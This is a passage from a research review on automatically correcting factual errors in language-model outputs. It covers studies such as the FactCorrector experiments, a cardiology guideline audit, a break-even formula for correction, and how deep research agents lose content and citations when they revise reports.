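| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| CRITIC | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RAC | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rewrite from memory | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Rewrite from a search for the question | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| FactCorrector | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

FactCorrector reduced the answers' factuality the least overall and improved it slightly in three columns. RAC improved factuality with two of the four models and was clearly the best corrector with gpt-oss, although according to the paper's text, every corrector except FactCorrector made the answers less factual.

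The original answers in the top row are identical in all four columns, yet their precision ranges from 0.69 to 0.89 depending on which model splits and checks the claims. In the last column, precision falls from 0.69 to 0.67 after revision, which shouldn't happen if the loop keeps a revision only when precision rises. Either the experiment didn't apply that rule, or the final scoring disagreed with the scoring inside the loop. Another table in the paper shows no change in this case, but that row is identical to Granite's and may be a copying mistake.

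A stricter test used 100 single claims, all assumed true. Each came with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it with misinformation. The right action was always to leave the claim alone, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the revised text kept the claim's meaning. Across five models, FactCorrector preserved between 60% and 97% of the claims, averaging 78%. RAC averaged 82%. The rewrite from memory preserved at most 40%, and the search-based rewrite at most 29%.

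The planted misinformation makes this test harder than ordinary correction. Still, FactCorrector changed the meaning of more than a fifth of the true claims, probably because FactReasoner had wrongly flagged them. These changes wouldn't show up in a gain in average precision on faulty texts.

### What the human evaluation found

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also had people compare 30 VELI5 answers with their corrections. The answers averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones.

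| Incorrect claims | Share | Correct claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not corrected, or corrected wrongly | 26.4% | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

In a typical answer, FactCorrector fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims. That may be acceptable when a third of the claims are wrong. In a report with 200 claims and four errors, the same rates would fix about three errors and lose about 54 correct claims. The real losses might be lower, since these answers needed heavy rewriting, but there is little reason to expect a system that rewrites whole answers to lose fewer correct claims when there are fewer errors.

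The sample is small and the results varied widely between answers. The annotators also took each claim's label as given and judged only whether the revision had corrected or preserved the claim. If FactReasoner had labelled a correct claim as incorrect, changing it could still count as a success.

### When the checker also guides the correction

In the main experiments, FactReasoner both selected the claims to correct and scored the results, and the same language model powered FactReasoner and the corrector. This setup can make the checker's mistakes look like improvements. Suppose a text has 20 claims, two of them unsupported, and the checker misses both and wrongly flags two supported claims. It measures precision as 0.90, which matches the true value. After the corrector deletes the two flagged claims, the checker passes every remaining claim and reports a precision of 1.00, but true precision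 has fallen to 0.89.

FactCorrector was guided by the same scorer that evaluated it and the other correctors were not, so the results can't separate that advantage from real accuracy. A single component can create the same problem. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and then removes any citation that its sentence doesn't need. The competition's citation-precision score penalises those citations, and the system scored 0.337, against 0.223 for the organisers' baseline. It scored 0.245 on agreement with the human-written articles, which no component directly targeted, while the baseline scored 0.298. Length may explain some of that gap, since the system aimed for at most 450 words and the human articles averaged 2,105.

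Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models revise answers to instructions with requirements that an ordinary program can test, such as a word limit. A program then graded the revisions. In a control, the model was told only to revise, with no feedback. It fixed 98 requirements that the original answers had failed and broke 56 that they had met. With feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the model fixed 90 and broke 331. Feedback from a judge that could see the instructions raised the pass rate by 3.8 percentage points, but the control raised it by 2.5, so without the control most of the improvement would have been wrongly attributed to the feedback.

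A program can't grade most factual corrections unless researchers inserted the errors themselves and recorded what they changed. For natural errors, researchers can score the revised text with a checker from a different model family. The new checker may be wrong, as the disagreement among the Leiden study's three judges showed, but an improvement that appears only in the original checker's scores is suspect.

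The new checker also needs access to the evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. However, giving a judge an approved text to compare against can make it less accurate. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge rejected accurate sentences that the reference didn't contain. For the same reason, it is probably better to test support using only the evidence, and to compare the revision with the original in a separate step.

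Different models can miss the same errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) used a model to confirm edits meant to alter how much a sentence claimed. The model rejected all 12 of the edits that the researchers had already verified, each time recognizing the change but treating it as unimportant. A check that relied on such a model could easily approve a revision that changes "may" to "must".

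People therefore need to inspect a sample of the edits, ideally without knowing which system made them. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEDGE* for systems that correct AI-generated images. They trained a critic on labels from an automatic detector, and its corrections scored 9.0 percentage points higher than an untrained critic's on the same detector. When one person checked a sample blind, the estimated gain shrank to 3.4 points. The sample should include edits to sentences that were already correct, since checking only successful repairs would miss any damage the system did.

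### Accepting a revision and stopping

The guards that need the least compute check features such as length and citations, not facts. Hasan and colleagues' system revises a draft only if it has fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources, or a substantial factual sentence with no citation. If the revision is too short, too long or has lost all its citations, the system keeps the original draft. This stops an editor from deleting almost everything, but it wouldn't catch a few missing facts. Hasan and colleagues didn't test how much the guard helped.

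A rule that accepts any increase in measured precision is vulnerable to noise. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that a model could give different verdicts on identical requests. In a text with 20 claims, one changed verdict moves precision by 0.05, enough for FactCorrector's rule to accept a useless revision. Running the checker twice on the unedited text would show how much the score varies by chance. The system could also reuse the old verdicts for unchanged sentences. If it tries several revisions and keeps the highest-scoring one, that score will tend to be too high, so the final figure should come from a fresh check.

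FactCorrector also accepts or rejects the whole revision, so one bad edit can cost several good ones. If the system stores its edits separately, it can judge them separately. A sensible rule, which nobody seems to have tested in this form, would accept an edit only if all of these hold:

- A verifier other than the one that flagged the claim finds that the evidence supports the new wording.
- Every supported claim in the original sentence is still there or appears elsewhere in the text.
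- The new sentence contains no additional unsupported claim.

The system would then check the affected paragraph as a whole, because edits that are sound alone can conflict.

Most of the benefit of repeated correction comes early. In a three-round test by Kumar and colleagues, feedback from a judge given the instructions raised the pass rate by 4.8 percentage points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. With feedback from a judge that wasn't given them, the rate fell every round, from 85.1% to 68.3%. The test measured instruction following, so the results may not apply to factual errors. Two rounds still seem a reasonable limit, though a text may contain errors even after it stops changing.

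### Finding the stage that failed

If errors remain at the final check, the overall score is not enough to tell whether the critic or the rewriting model caused them. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two in image editing by replacing the critic with a perfect one. Their benchmark lists what each image should contain and what is wrong with it, so a program could write the correct instruction for every failure, such as adding two more handbags to make four. They changed only the instructions, not the images or the editing model.

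| Source of the instructions | Repaired, of 1,324 faulty images | Broken, of 888 correct images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One general instruction for every image | 246 | 63 |
| Untrained critic | 226 | 23 |
| Trained critic | 420 | 18 |
| Perfect critic | 512 | 0 |

The difference between 226 and 512 is due to the untrained critic's mistakes. The other 812 images, or 61% of the failures, stayed faulty even with correct instructions, so a better critic alone would do little for most of the failures. With images from a newer generator, the share was 68%. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a second editing model on the first set, and 61% of the failures again remained. They had no perfect editor to test, so it isn't clear how many failures a better editor could fix.

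The table also shows why repairs and damage need separate counts. The general instruction repaired more images than the untrained critic did, but it damaged almost three times as many.

The same experiment is possible with text. Researchers could insert known errors into a sound report, which gives them the perfect critique for each one, and run the system three ways:

| Set-up | What it measures |
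| --- | --- |
| The system's own critiques and rewriting model | The overall result |
| Perfect critiques and the system's rewriting model | How much the detector and critic cost |
| The system's own critiques, with a person making the edits | How much the rewriting model costs |

Kumar and colleagues tested something close to the second set-up. They gave the rewriting model an exact list of the requirements it had failed. The pass rate levelled off at 93.1%, and the remaining failures came from the rewriting model itself.

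The checker can also fail, even when it has the evidence it needs. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one on 293 claims and stored the passages it had read for each verdict. When the collection of passages was small, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the evidence supported or refuted them, and the model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of these. Of those 33 cases, the model abstained in 15, and a validation rule overturned its verdict in the other 18.

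One of the 18 was a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because "supported" required at least one supporting passage and there was none. Such rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points on one of the three data sets, so they need testing too.

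More searching couldn't have fixed those errors, and the more elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. When the checker had to search full collections, such as some 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. A checker that does well with hand-picked evidence may therefore do much worse in use. The stored passages make it possible to tell a failed search from a misreading.

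## Errors introduced by correction

A correction system can add errors, usually when the detector flags a correct claim and the rewriting model changes it. Automatic scores tend to miss these errors, so people have to measure them by comparing the flagged claims, the edits and the evidence by hand. Masimov and colleagues did this for answers about cardiology guidelines.

### The cardiology audit

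The audit used 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology; 100 described a patient and 60 asked for specific facts, such as a treatment threshold. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to hedge and answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into atomic claims, compared each general medical claim with five retrieved passages, and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims. The system split and verified each new version in the same way, for up to three rounds.

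Masimov and colleagues tested four retrieval designs. The first searched a coarse index that kept most tables whole (525 passages), and the second searched a fine index that split the recommendation tables into single recommendations (1,035 passages). The other two also searched the fine index but filtered the results, one to the right guideline and the other to the right section of it. Each design ran three times on every question, giving 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four designs checked the same draft.

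The first check flagged 606 claims as refuted. Masimov and colleagues examined them all by hand, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones that looked like real errors. Many flags were for the same claim, so the last column counts distinct errors.

| Retrieval design | Flags | Real errors | Precision | Distinct errors caught, of 59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
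| Fine | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Fine, guideline filter | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Fine, guideline and section filter | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Across the four designs, 284 flags marked real errors. Another 235 marked claims that agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong. The other 87 marked the claims described earlier that matched an outside source or a different version of a guideline. A system that only has to match the supplied guidelines could reasonably flag those claims, and counting those flags as correct would raise precision to 61%.

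The figure of 235 is uncertain because the doctor reviewed only the candidates for real errors, not the claims labelled as verifier mistakes. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 235 claims using the same passages, it also refuted 113 of them. The two models may have made the same mistakes, or some of the human labels may be wrong.

### How a false flag becomes an error

Masimov and colleagues grouped the 606 flags into 160 distinct claims and traced what happened to each.

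| Outcome | Real errors | Verifier mistakes | Correct by another source or version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 | 9 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Varied between runs or designs | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 26 |

When a claim is really wrong, the evidence usually contains the right version. When the flag is false, the rewriting model has to make a change that the evidence can't justify. Take the passage about the Harwick bridge, which states that the county spent £41 million, £6 million more than the council had approved. A report that gives the approved budget as £35 million is correct, by subtraction. Suppose the verifier overlooks the subtraction and refutes the claim because "the passage gives £41 million".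 There are three likely results:

| Result | Text |
| --- | --- |
| The claim breaks | The council had approved £41 million for the bridge. |
| The claim weakens | The council had approved a budget for the bridge. |
| The claim never settles | The model keeps £35 million, and the verifier flags it again. |

If a verifier wrongly flags a correct claim and the correction makes it false, the new claim will probably pass the next check because it matches the verifier's mistake. A correction that only weakens the claim leaves it true but removes the figure.

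The rewriting model in the audit had little chance to recognize a correct claim that had been wrongly flagged. Masimov and colleagues describe a prompt that listed each refuted claim and the verifier's one-sentence reason, with instructions to fix those problems and keep everything else. The prompt doesn't seem to have included the guideline passages, so the model had to rely on the verifier's reason or its own memory. That may also be why only 38 of the 59 real errors were corrected. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), the rewriting model was given the correct value from a scientific database, and it repaired between 80% and 97% of the flagged errors.

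False criticism does similar damage when a model reviews its own work without evidence. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had five models answer materials science problems, look for mistakes and revise. The revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had first found a fault that wasn't there.

Claims that keep changing under revision are at least easy to detect. In *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model labeled whether a clinical note documented each symptom, then verified and revised its labels. Of the 367 labels sent for revision, 59 were still switching between yes and no after five rounds, and the system sent those to a person.

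### The break-even condition

A correction system does more good than harm if it repairs more claims than it breaks. That depends on three rates:

- p is flag precision, the share of flagged claims that are really wrong.
- f is the repair rate, the share of those wrong claims that the system fixes.
- h is the harm rate, the share of wrongly flagged claims that the system breaks.

Out of every 100 flags, the system repairs 100 × p × f claims and breaks 100 × (1 − p) × h. Correction therefore helps when:

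pf > (1 − p)h

Solving for p gives the break-even precision, h ÷ (f + h).

In the audit, the system flagged 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors, a precision of 0.37. It repaired 38 of the 59 errors, a repair rate (f) of 0.64, and broke 15 of the 101 wrongly flagged claims, a damage rate (h) of 0.15. Break-even precision is 0.15 ÷ (0.64 + 0.15), or about 0.19. The actual precision was higher, so correction did more good than harm by this measure, even though most of the flags were false.

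That result depends on several assumptions:

- **A repair is worth as much as a break costs.** The system made 38 repairs and 15 breaks. If breaking a correct claim is more than about 2.5 times as bad as leaving an error in place, correction wasn't worth it.
- **Weakening a correct claim costs nothing.** The system weakened 28 of the 101 wrongly flagged claims. If each counted as broken, h would be 0.43 and break-even precision 0.40, slightly above what the verifier achieved.
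- **The rates stay the same for other texts and detectors.** A stricter detector might leave only the most convincing false flags, which the rewriting model could be more likely to act on.
- **All the damage happens to flagged claims.** A model that rewrites a whole answer can also break claims that nobody flagged.

Deletion has a much higher break-even precision, 0.5, because it removes every flagged claim, right or wrong, which makes f and h both 1. The verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues used had a precision of 40.1% against the human labels, so deleting everything it flagged would remove more sound claims than errors, unless the annotators missed many errors.

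### Why accurate drafts are harder to improve

A detector's precision falls as the text gets cleaner, and Polat and colleagues write the condition in a form that shows the effect. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, r the share of those that the detector catches, and φ the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Correction then helps when:

e × r × f > (1 − e) × φ × h

Polat and colleagues tested their formula on molecular formulas. Models initially got 22% of these wrong. Using the measured detection and repair rates, Polat's formula predicted that 4.5% would still be wrong after correction, and 4% were.

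Now take a report with 200 claims, four of them wrong, and a detector that catches three. With the repair and harm rates from the cardiology audit, the outcome depends on how many sound claims the detector flags:

| Sound claims flagged | False flags | Flag precision | Errors repaired | Sound claims broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4 | 43% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 23% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
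| 10% | 20 | 13% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 17% | 33 | 8% | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The system breaks even at a false-flag rate of about 6.6%. At the rate estimated earlier for MiniCheck on news summaries, shown in the last row, it would break more than twice as many claims as it repaired. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) states the same requirement as a ratio between the two detection rates. In this example, the detector has to be at least 11 times as likely to flag a wrong claim as a sound one.

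When most claims in a text are already correct, a corrector can fix every error and still lower accuracy by breaking a small share of the correct claims. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calculates that if 95% of outputs are correct, this happens when the corrector breaks more than one in 19 of the correct ones. If 98% of a report's claims are correct, the limit is one in 49. FactCorrector, which rewrites whole answers, lost more than a quarter of the correct claims in its human evaluation, which would be far over that limit.

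Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides a good illustration of this effect. Zhang asked 29 models to reconsider their own answers without new evidence. Here are two of the results:

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
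| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it started with so many more right answers that its accuracy fell. In a test of 11 models on the reading questions, all five revision prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, while more forceful instructions to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

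Hooman and colleagues found a similar pattern when evidence was available. Overall, judged against a clinician's labels, their system's revisions corrected 98 labels and made 35 correct ones wrong. But for diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, where about nine in ten of the model's initial positive labels were right, revision corrected seven labels and made 15 correct ones wrong.

### What the 1.7% figure leaves out

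Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained genuine errors. They also conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. Both results count only claims that the verifier still refuted after the last round.

Of the 76 such claims, 27 were correct and 49 were wrong. The wrong claims were 26 original errors that the system had failed to fix, 17 errors that correction had introduced, three that came from guideline versions, and three new errors.

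Correction probably introduced more than 17 errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Masimov and colleagues mention 44 instances of correction harm. If the two counts use the same definition, the verifier accepted the other 27 damaged claims, and they aren't counted in the 1.7%.

The larger problem is errors in the claims that the verifier accepted from the start. The doctor reviewed 100 of these without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 452 errors among 14,274 accepted claims, with a range of 95 to 963.

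If the errors that the verifier missed stayed in the final answers, correction would have removed about a third of all errors, or between 19% and 62% given the uncertainty in the estimate. The drafts would have contained about 736 errors, of which the verifier caught 284 and missed 452. The final answers would contain about 501, which are the 452 missed errors and the 49 still flagged. If each missed error were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one. Errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely lower, but it could still be many times 1.7%.

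The claimed order-of-magnitude drop also mixes units, because it compares 284 flagged claims with 32 answers. The number of flagged claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

### A second audit in medicine

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a similar pipeline, mostly on questions about cancer treatment. The model wrote its first answer using retrieved guideline passages, then checked each claim against the results of a new search. It rewrote the claims it flagged as false, for up to three rounds, then rewrote the whole answer to include the corrections. Medically trained reviewers assessed the flags, the corrected claims and the final answers.

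| Model and questions | Flag precision | Real errors improved | Wrongly flagged claims made false | Answers better | Answers worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prostate cancer | 66% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, real patient cases | 85% | 97% | 17% | 50% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o, neurology | 86% | 92% | 0% | 7.7% | 3% |
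| MedGemma 27B, prostate cancer | 79% | 91% | 44% | 30% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, prostate cancer | 83% | 98% | 50% | 8% | 6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B, prostate cancer | 88% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B, prostate cancer | 80% | 82% | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The GPT-4o results are much better than those in the cardiology audit. One likely reason is that the verifier could also use the question as evidence, so it didn't flag patient details just because the guidelines lacked them. Flags were also rare, so the harm rates are based on very few claims. The 17% rate for real patient cases may represent a single broken claim.

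All eight rows are far above the break-even precision for flagged claims, but Qwen 3 made almost as many answers worse as better, and OpenBioLLM made 10% worse and only 4% better. The reviewers found that every error corrected with OpenBioLLM had improved and that no wrongly flagged claim had become false, so the damage must have come from elsewhere, most likely the final rewrite of the whole answer. The break-even formula doesn't account for this kind of harm, which is another reason to edit only the affected sentences and compare the complete texts afterwards.

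Some systems seem to do very little harm. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of language models with tools, automatic checking removed a net 10 errors in 64 cases and turned no correct answer into a wrong one. But with so few cases, the true harm rate could still be as much as 4.6%, which would be too high for a report in which 98% of the claims are already correct.

Studies that look only at real errors can't show how often correction harms sentences that were already correct. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 correctly fixed 95% of the errors it had detected and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 91%. Those repair rates are good, but they cover only real errors.

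### What reduced the harm

**Better retrieval** helped a little in the cardiology audit. With both filters, the system had the highest precision and caught the most distinct errors. It also reached a version with no refuted claims in 95.1% of cases, compared with 85.2% to 89.5% for the other designs. However, the small gain in precision could be due to chance, and the filter relied on knowing which section of the guideline each question came from. For a report, the nearest equivalent is to search the source the sentence cites first.

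Three runs together caught between 71% and 80% of the 59 known errors, compared with between 35.6% and 41.2% for a single run. Only about 12% of the errors caught by a given design were caught in all three runs. Some of this variation may come from the drafts, since each run seems to have started with a newly written answer that may not have contained the same errors. Running a verifier three times on one finished report might therefore help less.

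Pooling flags from all the runs and designs also collects false ones. Only 37% of the distinct flagged claims were real errors. Of the claims that all four designs flagged, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those that only one design flagged. It therefore makes sense to pool flags when deciding what to examine, but to require agreement between designs before making an automatic edit.

**A second verifier** removed more than half of the false flags. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims again, with the same prompt and passages. Here is what would have happened if the system had acted only when both models refuted a claim:

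| Rule | Flags | Real errors | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 606 | 284 | 322 | 47% |
| Both models refute the claim | 383 | 234 | 149 | 61% |

The second model would also have blocked the edit in 20 of the 44 instances of correction harm, but using it would have left 50 real errors in the text. A verifier from another company might do better, because GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and may overlook some of the same problems when verifying them.

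*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for finding mistakes in published AI papers. GPT-5 flags possible mistakes, and a second GPT-5 call checks each one and removes false positives. The component that proposes fixes can also answer "No immediate fix". A rewriting model that had this option and could see the evidence wouldn't have to either introduce an error into a sound claim or weaken it.

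A verifier can flag a correct claim when its reference measures something different, so it is important to check the reference too. Polat and colleagues compared models' answers about band gaps, a property of materials, with a database of computed values. These values are lower than laboratory measurements, so the verifier flagged 116 answers, of which 107 were correct measured values. A second verifier using the same database would probably repeat the mistake. When Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the measured error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. In a report, the same problem could arise with revenue for different financial years or casualty figures from different dates.

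### Where to spend human review

People can't reread every claim in a long report, but disagreement between verifiers shows where to look first. In the cardiology audit, GPT-5.4 also judged 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted and disputed 11 of them. The doctor found errors in three of those 11 (27.3%), compared with two of 89 claims that both models accepted (2.2%).

If those rates hold, a person who reviewed only the disputed 3.7% of accepted claims would find about a third of the errors that the first verifier missed. This estimate is rough because it rests on 11 claims, and the true error rate among disputed claims could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%. About two-thirds of the missed errors would be in claims that both models accepted, so a small random sample of those is worth reading too.

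Disputed flags are a good second priority for human review. When GPT-5.4 disagreed with a flag from GPT-4.1-mini, the claim was wrong in 50 of 223 cases (22%). That is barely above the break-even precision of 19%, so automatic correction would gain almost nothing. A person can decide whether to edit each claim instead. Claims that keep changing between rounds are also worth reviewing, as in Hooman and colleagues' system, which sent only 1.5% of its labels to a person.

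All five errors the doctor found among the accepted claims were slight distortions, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, or a recommendation one grade too strong. Masimov and colleagues think comparing the numbers and the strength of each recommendation with the retrieved passages would have caught four of the five. An ordinary program could do some of this checking.

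## Correcting long research reports

A deep research agent is a system of one or more language models that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Such reports are harder to correct than short answers because the same fact can appear in the summary, the body and the conclusion, and other claims can depend on it. An edit can also leave a citation attached to a sentence that the cited page doesn't support.

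### One wrong figure in three places

Suppose an agent writes a 30-page report on transport in the county that built the Harwick bridge. This time the facts come from two sources. Source 4, a news article, states that the bridge opened in May 2019 and ran £6 million over budget. Source 9, the county's accounts, gives the cost of the bridge as £41 million and the cost of a bypass as £20 million. The agent mistakes the overspend for the cost and uses it three times:

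| Place | Draft | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | The Harwick bridge cost £6 million, less than a third of the price of the bypass. | The Harwick bridge cost £41 million, about twice the price of the bypass. |
| Chapter 3 | The bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £6 million [4]. | The bridge opened in 2019 [4] at a cost of £41 million [9]. |
| Conclusion | For the price of another bypass, the county could build three more bridges at six million pounds each. | For the price of another bridge, £41 million, the county could build two more bypasses. |

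A search for "£6 million" would miss the conclusion, where the amount is written in words. Changing only the figure in the summary would create a new error, because £41 million is not less than a third of £20 million. Changing only the figure in chapter 3 would leave the new figure attributed to source 4, which doesn't give the cost. The conclusion needs the most thought because its comparison reverses. If the report recommends bridges over bypasses, someone has to reconsider that recommendation.

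If a report contains three errors about the same quantity, a verifier that judges each claim separately may catch only one or two, and fixing only those would make the report contradict itself. To prevent this, the system can search the list of atomic claims from the detection stage for other claims about the same subject and quantity, then put all their locations into one critique before any edit is made.

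Claims that depend on the figure without repeating it are harder to find. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that maps such links in advance. It splits a document into units such as paragraphs and tables, and a language model records which units refer to others or need them to make sense. The tool also links units on similar topics. When someone changes a unit, the editing model receives that unit, the ones it depends on and the ones that depend on it, usually 10% to 15% of the text.

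LEDGER's consistency score averaged 76% across 1,900 test cases and six models, compared with 57% when the model was given the whole document. Removing the dependency links lowered LEDGER's score to 62%. But the score comes from programs that check cross-references, terminology and section numbering, so it doesn't measure whether the tool would find a recommendation that rests on a wrong cost. When the model searches for unstated dependencies, it typically compares each unit with only five to ten nearby ones, so it could miss a link between chapter 3 and a conclusion 25 pages later unless their topics are similar enough to connect them.

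### What agents lose when they revise

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested whether deep research agents can revise a report without damaging it. It used 266 research questions, each with a list of points that a good report should cover. An agent wrote a report, a language model playing the user gave feedback, and the agent revised the report. The feedback named one missing point, asked for a format change such as adding a glossary, or told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it.

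Another model judged how well each version covered the listed points. Two of the researchers checked 60 of these judgements and agreed with about 96% of them. The break rate is how often the revision covered a point less well than the first version did, counting only points that the first version covered at least partly. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited pages support.

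The table shows the results when the feedback named one missing point. The last column is an unweighted average across the three sets of questions.

| Agent | Requested points added | Break rate | Change in citation faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −14.5 points |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −19.5 points |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −6.9 points |
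| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | – |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | −4.8 points |

(Tongyi's developers didn't train it to cite sources.)

The agents nearly always did what the user asked, but they lost or weakened almost a third of the points they had already covered. For every agent except DR Tulu, the revised reports covered less overall than the originals, even with the new point added. Even requests about format, which shouldn't affect content, had an average break rate of 21%. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, the agents' break rates ranged from 16% to 28%.

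Citations got worse. OpenAI's agent made fewer supported claims and cited fewer sources. After Sonar was told to reflect, 68% of its reports had no citations. In one example, a report on DeepSeek's models went from 34 references to 20, and a section that had cited seven sources lost its citation markers.

Later revisions also undid some earlier ones. Chen and colleagues ran three revisions in a row on a subset of 75 questions. Sonar's reports met 90% of the requests made so far after the first revision but only 66% after the third, although the earlier feedback was still in the agent's context. Feedback that named several missing points at once increased coverage more than feedback that named one, and it had a lower break rate. This is another reason to collect all the critiques before rewriting.

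Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on the same subset. One had GPT-4.1 turn the feedback into a plan of specific, local edits. The other had a separate editor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with web search, revise the report.

| Agent and remedy | Break rate | Change in citation faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, none | 29.6% | −22.2 points |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | −26.3 points |
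| OpenAI, separate editor | 10.7% | −30.4 points |
| DR Tulu, none | 25.6% | −4.1 points |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +1.3 points |
| DR Tulu, separate editor | 9.5% | −8.4 points |

The separate editor preserved the most content but damaged citations the most. Comparing only the claims in the two versions would therefore miss much of the harm.

Most of the feedback asked for missing material, which tends to lead to larger edits than correcting a figure does. The agents were also free to rewrite the whole report, and their models date from 2025, so current models may do better. OpenAI's stronger o3 agent still had a break rate of 19% with content feedback, though on only ten questions. Applying stored edits only to the marked spans avoids most of this risk.

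### Repairing citations

A correctly formatted citation can still point to a page that doesn't support the sentence. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that repairs only the formatting of citations. It fixes mismatched brackets and replaces file names with web addresses. If an article mentions a source's file name without citing it, the program adds the citation as a separate sentence at the end. The developers designed these steps to improve an automatic score and acknowledge that the program doesn't check whether the cited pages support the text.

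Checking whether a citation supports a sentence requires reading the source. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested a citation auditor by redirecting some citations in scientific writing to the wrong papers. The auditor caught every redirected citation in three runs, with no false alarms on the untouched ones, and usually named the paper that the sentence should cite. In one case, the sentence was about robust loss functions, and the auditor's explanation was that the cited paper instead proposed a way of correcting the loss. Real citation errors are probably harder to catch, because the cited page often supports only part of the sentence.

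Once the auditor finds a bad citation, the system can drop the claim, rewrite it to match the source or attach a different source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) compared these repairs on short briefs that a small Qwen3 model wrote about 63 research questions. Each question came from a published paper, whose references served as the sources a good brief should cite.

| Version | Cited claims that the source supports | Expected sources cited |
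| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 43.7% | 38.5% |
| Drop weak claims | 68.9% | 26.7% |
| Rewrite weak claims | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Attach different citations | 67.2% | 27.5% |

All three repairs made the remaining citations much more reliable, but the repaired briefs cited fewer of the expected sources. Chaganti's combined score, the product of these two measures, rose only slightly, from 0.168 for the draft to between 0.184 and 0.197 for the repairs.

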